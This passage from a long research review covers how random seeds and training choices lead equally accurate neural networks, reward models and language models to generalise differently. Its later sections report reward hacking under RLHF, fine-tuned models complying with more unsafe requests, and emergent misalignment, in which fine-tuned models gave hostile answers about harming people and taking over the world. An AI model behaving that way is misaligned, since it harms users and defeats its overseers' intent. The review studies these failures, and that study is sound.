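minimize ‖θ‖ subject to f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i,

where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared output weights. For any given W, this problem has exactly one solution. The optimizer's inductive bias therefore removes all the ambiguity in θ, and any remaining difference between runs comes from W.

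When n, N and d are all large, almost every draw of W leads to the same risk, which here is the average squared error. To compare two draws, let h₁ and h₂ be their errors (output minus correct answer) on the same input. The average squared difference between the two networks' outputs is

E[(h₁ − h₂)²] = E[h₁²] + E[h₂²] − 2·E[h₁h₂] = 2·risk − 2·E[h₁h₂].

The difference is zero if the networks compute the same function. If their errors are unrelated, the last term vanishes and the difference is twice the risk. D'Amour and colleagues found that the difference is small compared with the risk when the network has far fewer hidden units than examples. It grows quickly as N increases, and over a wide range it is close to twice the risk. The two networks are then equally accurate, but their errors are nearly orthogonal, so knowing where one is too high gives almost no information about where the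 other is.

This makes it possible to shift the test inputs in a way that harms one network and spares the other. Part of what each network computes is a linear function b · x, where b is its own imperfect estimate of a. Adding a small fixed vector x₀ to every test input changes the network's output by about b · x₀ on average and the correct answer by a · x₀, so

risk after the shift ≈ risk before the shift + ((a − b) · x₀)².

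D'Amour and colleagues chose an x₀ at right angles to a, which leaves every correct answer unchanged, and pointed it along the rest of one network's b. In their simulations with 80 inputs, this shift roughly tripled that network's risk. It barely changed the risk of a network with an independent draw of W, because the rest of that network's b points mostly in another direction.

Such a shift is unlikely to happen by accident, because the researchers calculated it from the weights of the network they targeted. The result proves that equally accurate networks can have different weak points, but it doesn't estimate how much they would differ on a typical unfamiliar input. Real networks also share more of their errors, as the ResNet-50 runs did on ObjectNet.

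### Counting brackets or nesting them

In the random-feature network, chance picks one function from a continuous range. The outcome can be very different when a task has a few distinct solutions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to answer yes or no to strings of up to 40 round brackets.

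Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. The answer is yes under the counting rule if the string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither.

The rules disagree about a string such as `())(`. It has two opening and two closing brackets, so the counting rule gives yes. The nesting rule gives no, because the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to match. At that point the running count of opening brackets minus closing brackets, which goes 1, 0, −1, 0 from left to right, drops below zero. Li and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 strings of this kind. The table shows how these two rules, and a third that some of the models used, apply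 to four short strings.

| String | Kind of string | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Familiar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | Familiar | No | No | Yes |
| `())(` | Unfamiliar | Yes | No | Yes |
| `)(()` | Unfamiliar | Yes | No | No |

All 270 models were right on at least 99% of held-out familiar strings. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models always answered yes, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 answered no at least 90% of the time, which is close to the nesting rule, although only three models followed that rule without exception. A further 18 answered yes if the string began with an opening bracket and no if it began with a closing one. These 18 gave nearly identical answers to the same strings, so they were not guessing, even though they answered no only about 55% of the time. That rate reflects the test set, in which about 55% of strings begin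 with a closing bracket.

The 18 models can't have relied on the first symbol for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about a quarter of them. Li and colleagues suspect that the models' reliance on it for unfamiliar strings is left over from early training. Many of the models that ended up counting went through a stage when they answered no to about 55% of the unfamiliar strings. Training may then have taught the 18 models to override the first symbol on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

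All 18 models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help reduce the loss, which would explain why no model trained with it kept the behavior. But this is still a hypothesis, since nobody has found the part of the network that produces the behavior.

### Depth, weight decay and luck

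The number of layers strongly affected which rule a model learned. One-layer models either counted or used the first symbol. Two-layer models leaned toward nesting, and 98% of them answered no to at least a fifth of the unfamiliar strings. Three-layer models varied most. Of the 90 three-layer models, 20 were close to pure counting, 13 to pure nesting, and the rest were in between.

Weight decay made counting more likely in models with one or three layers and nesting more likely in models with two. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training finds the simplest rule, because the simplest rule would then have to depend on the depth of the network. The number of attention heads (components that control which parts of the string affect the calculation) made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time.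 Every LSTM output "no" for more than 60% of the unfamiliar strings, so none had learned the counting rule.

The researchers trained 15 models with each combination of settings, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, often changed the share of "no" answers by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. The two had about equally large effects.

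There are 2^1000 ways, or about 10^301, to answer a test of 1,000 strings with two possible answers each. The training labels are compatible with all of them, and two picked at random would agree on about half the strings. But the models from 270 runs clustered around only three rules, so the architecture and the optimizer must have made most of the other possibilities very unlikely.

However, only about half of the runs counted above are close to one of the three rules. The others all have two or three layers and answer "no" to an intermediate share of the strings. They may be mixing the three rules or following different ones, but the share alone isn't enough to tell which, because many different answer patterns give the same share.

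### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which rule a model would use without showing it any unfamiliar strings. They looked at the attention heads at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions by consistently giving one group more weight. Counting brackets does not require this distinction. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

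Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered no to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the models that answered this way had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model leans toward nesting, though its absence is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't.

The researchers also tested predictions on models they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the middle column, the predictor's training data included models with the same settings as the test models. In the last column, it included no models with the same combination of depth and weight decay.

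| Information used | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If researchers have already seen how other models with the same settings behave, the settings are the best predictor of how a new model will behave. This suggests that the developers' deliberate choices determine much of the outcome, even though the labels do not. For an untried combination of settings, the settings are almost useless for predicting behavior, but the attention patterns still help.

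The presence of a hierarchical head can predict that a model will follow the nesting rule, even when the head doesn't help it do so. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removed any such pattern. After this change, models whose heads had consistently favored the offending positions followed the nesting rule less often. But models with a more common type of hierarchical head, which favored the other positions in the unfamiliar strings, followed it more often. On familiar strings, the change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Some parts of a network can therefore strongly affect its answers to unfamiliar strings while hardly affecting the training loss, so the optimizer gets little signal to correct them.

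The largest of these transformers had only about 153,000 weights, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for. They also had hundreds of models to learn the telltale patterns from. A developer with one large model and no list of candidate rules would have a much harder time.

### How the training data set the odds

Training data can affect which rule a model learns even if they never show which answer is right when the rules give different answers. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed this by training transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). In every training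 question, both rules moved the same word.

The two rules form different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Qin and colleagues tested the models on sentences like this, so a model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

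The models also had a second task, repeating a statement. The statements could have a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing", because repeating them reveals nothing about how to form a question. Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the statements, training with 50 seeds each time. None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when no statements had such a clause, but most did when all of them had one.

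Qin and colleagues explain this by how the position of extra clauses affects what a model needs in order to predict the next word. If the clauses come only at the end of a sentence, each verb is close to its subject, and short-range word patterns are enough. A clause in the middle separates the main verb from its subject, so the model has to track which verb belongs to which noun. Once it has learned to do this for the statements, it can do the same for the questions.

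Later experiments mixed the two kinds of statement in five different proportions. When just 1% of the statements were the simpler kind, runs were noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When 99% were, the typical run learned the linear rule. All the runs answered familiar questions perfectly.

### Why some runs never settle

Accuracy on the unfamiliar questions often swung widely during training, even while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 2,000 steps and measured the instability of a run by

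average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous copy|.

In all five mixtures, every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%. The mixture affected how many runs ended at each extreme and how many never settled. When 10% of the statements were the simpler kind, for instance, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%. Two developers with the same data could therefore get models that consistently follow opposite rules.

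Qin and colleagues attribute this to competition between the rules. A run that applies one rule to every question already answers the training questions perfectly, so switching rules would not lower its loss. A run with an intermediate score uses each rule some of the time, and small changes in the weights can change which one it applies to a given sentence. In a balanced mixture, part of the data favors the linear rule and part favors the hierarchical one, so more runs keep using both.

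But a run can be stable without having learned a general rule. When the statements came in fewer than 5 grammatical structures, the models were stable because they had memorized those structures. They applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with a structure they had seen or one very similar, but did no better than chance on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and runs reliably settled on a rule with 50 or more.

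When training stops can matter as much as the seed. On the original version of the dataset, every run scored 0% on the unfamiliar questions around when the training loss leveled off. Many runs' scores later rose well above 0%, often with large swings along the way. A developer who stopped training when the loss leveled off would have concluded that this pipeline always teaches the linear rule.

These models had a vocabulary of 72 words and learned from sentences generated by a simple grammar. In ordinary text, many features could favor one rule or another at the same time, so the exact percentages would not carry over. Qin and colleagues did find the same pattern, stable at the extremes and unstable in the middle, in a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present tense.

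### Basins in the loss landscape

The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT also show signs of distinct groups. One can think of a network's weights as its position in a landscape with one dimension for each weight, where the height at any point is the loss. A basin is a region of low loss. To find out whether two trained networks, A and B, are in the same basin, researchers can blend their weights,

weights(α) = α·A + (1 − α)·B,

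and measure the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. If it stays low all the way, the two are in the same basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Earlier research had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights usually share one basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the BERT copies in pairs, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI validation data, and found two groups instead. Barriers were low within each group and higher between them. The smaller group had 12 members.

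| | Larger basin (88 runs) | Smaller basin (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on lexical overlap pairs that are not entailed | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation between runs on those pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

None of the 12 runs in the smaller basin scored above about 16% on the lexical overlap pairs, but they did comparatively well on the constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these runs treat a sentence largely as an unordered collection of words. The runs in the larger basin rely more on grammatical structure, which helps them with swapped subjects and objects but also makes them more prone to the constituent shortcut.

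Runs can get stuck in a basin. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 copies of BERT learning to recognize duplicate questions and again found two groups. As training went on, runs near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but runs deep inside the smaller one moved closer to its center, so more training would not have brought all the runs together.

Judging by the averages and standard deviations in the table, the basins account for only roughly 30% of the variance in BERT's scores on the lexical overlap pairs. Most of the rest is variation among the 88 runs in the larger basin. The runs in the smaller basin were also slightly less accurate on familiar data (MNLI).

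Curved paths of nearly constant loss also connect the two basins, and Juneja and colleagues found them easily. Copies of RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, showed no clear groups at all. When the researchers trained BERT's new classifier layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network, the groups largely disappeared. Whether separate basins form therefore seems to depend on the model and the fine-tuning method.

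*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) investigated where in the network the two kinds of BERT run differ. The researchers took the ten runs with the best lexical overlap scores and the ten with the worst, and joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Joining two runs from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joining runs from different groups also barely reduced it if the cut came early, but reduced it noticeably if the cut came in the last quarter of the network. The runs therefore seem to process sentences similarly until the final layers. As with the brackets, the researchers could see this difference using only familiar data.

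### Behavior that is predictable far from the data

Some behavior on very unfamiliar inputs is similar in every run. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that very large, simple ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any straight line away from the origin. If such a network learned y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1, its predictions far outside that range would follow a nearly straight line. They would be badly wrong, but we could anticipate their general shape from the theorem.

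Photographs become unfamiliar in another way. Their pixel values stay within the usual range, but they show something new or have a different style. Researchers have often assumed that networks respond erratically to such inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that the outputs usually drift toward a constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input at all:

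best constant = the value c that minimizes the average of ℓ(c, yᵢ) over the training examples.

For a classifier, this means giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common labels, each would get 10%. Kang and colleagues found the drift in eight datasets of images and text, with five training runs for each. The text result is weaker evidence than the image results, because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that a model had misclassified, and a model is probably less confident about those anyway.

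Their explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds strongly only to certain patterns in the previous layer's output. Unfamiliar images tend not to produce these patterns, so the signal from the image weakens from layer to layer. What remains comes from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and in a trained network these add up to roughly the best constant answer. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and proved related results for a simplified kind of network.

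Developers can use this to choose how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant policy is to decline. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers earned about as much on familiar images but almost never declined on unfamiliar ones.

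Outputs do not always drift toward a constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant. When photographs were blurred, the estimates of a network that predicted people's ages drifted toward the constant, but they rose higher and higher when the photographs were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

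Even when the drift occurs, different runs can still predict different labels. If a network gives all ten labels a probability of about 10%, a tiny difference between two runs can change which label is most probable. This may be one reason the ResNet-50 runs disagreed so often on ObjectNet, though Kang and colleagues did not test it.

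## Does the divergence persist in larger language models and in reward models?

Most of the models described so far are small by current standards, and the seed might affect larger ones less. Researchers have repeated pre-training for models with up to several billion weights, but only fine-tuning for models about a hundred times that size. One of the most complete experiments concerns reward models, which developers use to steer language models toward responses that people like.

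### Twenty-five reward models for one task

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Training usually assumes the formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents, with rewards in place of scores. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The preference data therefore don't determine this constant for any prompt. This is harmless when one reward model ranks responses to one prompt, but it matters when developers combine several models.

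For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pre-training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: rating summaries of Reddit posts, rating an assistant's replies for helpfulness, and checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The table shows their average accuracy on held-out data in percent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models in brackets.

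| Weights | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 66.7 (0.7) | 86.7 (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 68.5 (0.4) | 88.3 (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.6) | 91.3 (0.5) |

### Choosing the best of many responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

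This changes the kind of response that matters. Suppose a reward model gives far too high a score to 2% of responses. The error would hardly affect its accuracy on held-out pairs, but at least one such response will appear among 64 candidates about 73% of the time, and it may well win. The larger n is, the less the winners resemble ordinary responses. A standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

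ln n − (n − 1)/n

between the selected responses and the original ones. That is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64.

Eisenstein and colleagues checked how often two reward models selected the same response out of 16. Two models that chose at random would agree about 6% of the time. The table shows the percentage agreement for pairs that did and did not share a pre-training run.

| Weights | Summaries, shared | Summaries, different | Helpfulness, shared | Helpfulness, different |
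|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| 770 million | 65.1 | 39.4 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Reward models from different pre-training runs chose different responses more than half the time at every size, and larger models did not clearly agree more often. Among pairs that shared a pre-training run, agreement fell as size increased, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more at 3 billion weights than at 220 million.

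These figures overstate how much the disagreement matters, because two models can select different responses when several candidates are about equally good. The rewards themselves are a better measure. For Reddit summaries, the models with 3 billion weights gave an average response a reward of 0.67. The best of 64 responses got 2.88 from the model that selected it, 2.63 from models with the same pre-training and 2.35 from models with different pre-training. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained when models from other pre-training runs scored the response.

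Some of the missing quarter is inevitable, because picking the highest of many imperfect scores favors responses that the selecting model overrates. But this does not explain why models with the same pre-training as the selecting model gave higher rewards than the others, since neither group was used in the selection. The models with the same pre-training must share some of the selecting model's errors.

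The disagreement grows when developers train a language model against the reward instead of just selecting responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training program adjusts the language model to maximize

average reward − λ · (divergence from the original model),

where a small λ lets the model move further from its original behavior. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled responses at intervals during this process and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when λ was small and the reward models came from different pre-training runs.

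Reward models can disagree even when they share almost all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that each have their own small output layer, trained on top of the same frozen language model with 2 billion weights. Their rewards for the same responses varied substantially. The differences between their rewards for two responses to the same prompt also varied substantially, so the disagreement isn't only a matter of each model adding a different constant to all its rewards for a prompt, which wouldn't change how it ranks the responses.

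### What ensembles fix and what they miss

If reward models make different errors, combining them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and combined their rewards by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last option penalizes responses that the models disagree about. To make the rewards comparable across models, they added a small term to the training objective that pushed the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero, which fixes the additive constant that preference comparisons leave undetermined.

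The win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the original language model. The table gives win rates in percent for the 3-billion-weight models. The ensembles use the average of their five rewards.

| Selection by | Summaries (best of 64) | Helpfulness (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five models, same pre-training | 87.3 | 80.5 |
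| Five models, different pre-training | 90.0 | 81.6 |

The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, as the evaluator. Ensembles again beat single models on both tasks, but ensembles whose members differed in pre-training did significantly better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning on just one task, summarization.

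Under RLHF, the language model exploited errors in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Ensembles reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When training used a single reward model of the smallest size for Reddit summaries, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the larger model's score for the resulting summaries from −0.40 to −1.78. When training used five such models from different pre-training runs, the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82.

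Ensembles cannot correct an error that their members share. After RLHF for helpfulness with a reward model ensemble, about half of the responses contained lists. The same was true for three of the ensemble's five members when each was used alone. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data contained lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the data did not directly favor lists. This suggests a shared inductive bias rather than a structural failure.

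The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the posts. The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, so the failure may be partly structural. Training for faithfulness instead produced short summaries with few numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that RLHF moves responses so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. If so, agreement within an ensemble is least informative for these distant responses, where developers most need it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns of shared failures and cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who used disagreement between reward models to decide which examples people should label next and found that it worked no better than choosing at random.

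### Fifty pre-training runs

Reward models are a hard case because best-of-n selection and RLHF both favor responses that the reward model scores too highly. To see how much the seed matters in ordinary use, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 language models in *PolyPythias*, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The models learned from the same 300 billion or so tokens (words or pieces of words), but the seed changed their starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches.

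Most measures were stable across runs. Runs with models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and their internal representations contained about the same amount of recoverable grammatical information. The runs also went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

Their individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

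κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found that it settled at about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If each question has four equally popular answers, this means that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, early in training when the models knew very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started out with the same wrong default answers, in which case high agreement between seeds was a sign of ignorance.

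Only two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, both of them models with 410 million weights. In each, the training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. A developer would notice such a spike, so these failed runs don't belong in the near-optimal set. Statistics of their weights departed from the normal pattern well before their test scores fell. However, these statistics could not predict a run's final accuracy until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, too late to save much computation.

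Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Researchers attributed similar variation in BERT largely to the pre-training seed, but van der Wal and colleagues blame the tests' small size and poor quality.

Larger models seem to be more alike in their ordinary predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token. The predictions quickly became similar, then diverged sharply, and slowly became more similar again late in training. This last phase was faster in larger models and did not occur in the smaller ones. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

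Results for models with over a billion weights depend on what researchers measure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy among eight models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights varied. Results were fairly stable on one test of everyday reasoning and on predicting Wikipedia text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over a set of tests. Both papers' results can hold, because averaging over many tests can hide variation on individual tests, as averaging over sentence templates did in HANS.

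### Skills that only some runs learn

Some skills are present in one training run and almost absent in another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

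Let p be the share of runs that succeed, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of successful and failed runs. Then

average score = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

standard deviation due to the clusters = (m₁ − m₀) · √(p(1 − p)).

As models grew, p rose gradually, and the average score rose with it. But a researcher who trains only one model per size sees a sudden jump if the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds. Zhao and colleagues argue that this explains some of the "emergent" abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models grow. According to the second formula, differences between seeds are largest when half the runs succeed and disappear when nearly all fail or nearly all succeed.

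Zhao and colleagues also found the clusters when they used a continuous measure of error, so the clusters are not just a result of marking each answer right or wrong.

Repeating the pre-training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of models released with their weights. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained the model on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

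When 10% of the training data were exam questions, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two clusters by exam score. Some scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, and others scored 25% or more. Random guessing would score 25%, so the clusters mainly reflect whether a run learned the format. All the runs with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher on the same mixture. The runs' training losses had a smooth distribution with a single peak, so a developer could not have detected the split in exam scores from them. All the runs kept most of their original weights, which probably makes them more alike than models pre-trained separately.

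Zhao and colleagues also repeated the question-forming experiment of Qin and colleagues, in which two grammatical rules fit every training question. They used a mixture where 90% of the statements favored the hierarchical rule. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on the unfamiliar questions, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Adding layers made individual runs more consistent but increased the differences between runs.

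### How attention patterns make the timing random

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of this randomness in the 50 models that van der Wal and colleagues studied. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some runs of smaller models never did. The runs that learned it did so at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

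The probability of the right answer stayed near zero for much of training, then jumped from one saved copy of the model to the next. At the same time, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to focus on particular positions, such as the previous token or the token that the model needed to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy of the model that failed the task and forced 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns from the next copy. This recovered most of the missing ability, even though the rest of the network was unchanged. They found the same thing on three other tasks. They had picked the 16 heads because changing them helped on the same prompt, so the result shows that the model lacked the right attention patterns for that prompt, but it is weaker evidence about how general the mechanism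 is.

They then trained a small transformer on an artificial task in which each output depends on three of 16 inputs. The network made no progress for long stretches and then suddenly learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When the researchers biased the network's attention toward the relevant inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The hard part is therefore finding the relevant inputs, which a run has to do by chance before the loss can guide further learning.

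These experiments test capabilities, and their results may not apply to values. Copying a number helps a model predict text, so training reinforces the skill once it appears, and larger models learn it more reliably. If two sets of values lead to the same behavior throughout training, the loss does not favor either, so larger models have no similar reason to converge on one. The grammatical rules are a closer comparison, and larger models still split between the two. This is only weak evidence about values, though, because a rule for moving verbs is very different from a value.

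### Fine-tuning again with a new seed

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so researchers have been able to repeat it on larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built around a 2-billion-weight language model on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, using six seeds and the same starting weights. The word error rate varied across runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of other recordings. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points.

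The run with the fewest errors on audiobooks had the most on Common Voice, though with six runs this would happen by chance one time in six. In a version with 8 billion weights and three seeds, the range was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice. Part of the decrease on Common Voice is due to using fewer seeds, since three runs usually cover a narrower range than six.

Fine-tuning runs of the same model can agree in some respects and differ in others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length. But the share of questions that a run never answered in the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training methods tested.

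Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with more of 440 unsafe requests than the original models did. The largest spread between seeds was from 73% to 82% compliance. A range of nine points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points, compared with a noise bound of 2.4 for 440 requests. But Fraser and colleagues made many such comparisons, so chance could account for much of the largest spread.

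The most direct evidence on values comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which describes three language models trained on political preferences by five methods. Across three seeds, the typical standard deviation of a score for agreement with Democratic positions was between 0.012 and 0.076, or roughly one to eight percentage points if the score is read as a share. The spread was smallest for direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and the training data addressed these preferences directly, so the experiment does not show how much models would vary on values that the training data did not address.

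### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including statements about harming people and taking over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful case because the behavior is broad and the fine-tuning data contains no direct requests for it.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using two seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. The table lists the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one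 seed, and asterisks mark the significant results.

| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

A researcher who ran only one seed could therefore have reached either conclusion about three of the 12 models. The effect sizes are more informative than the asterisks, since 0.99 and 1.02 are nearly equal but fall on different sides of the threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the second seed doubled the effect. The effect generally increased with model size, and the only two models that showed it on both seeds had over 200 billion weights, so larger models were not safer here.

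The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during the 40 training steps and looked for the last copy without a significant effect. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both, by which time the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task.

The seed mattered less when the training data were closer to the behavior being tested. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned.

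Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less room for variation. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, using a range of learning schedules, which control how much the weights are adjusted at each stage of training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned despite fitting the training data at least as well. These differences in alignment shrank as they added test questions, and they found no clearly better-aligned solution. But they varied the schedule rather than the seed, and they made this comparison for only one combination of model and dataset.

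Measurement problems make all these spreads harder to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the model that scores the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If so, changing the order of the examples might also have a large effect, though the experiments did not test this.

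### Why the largest runs have no repeats

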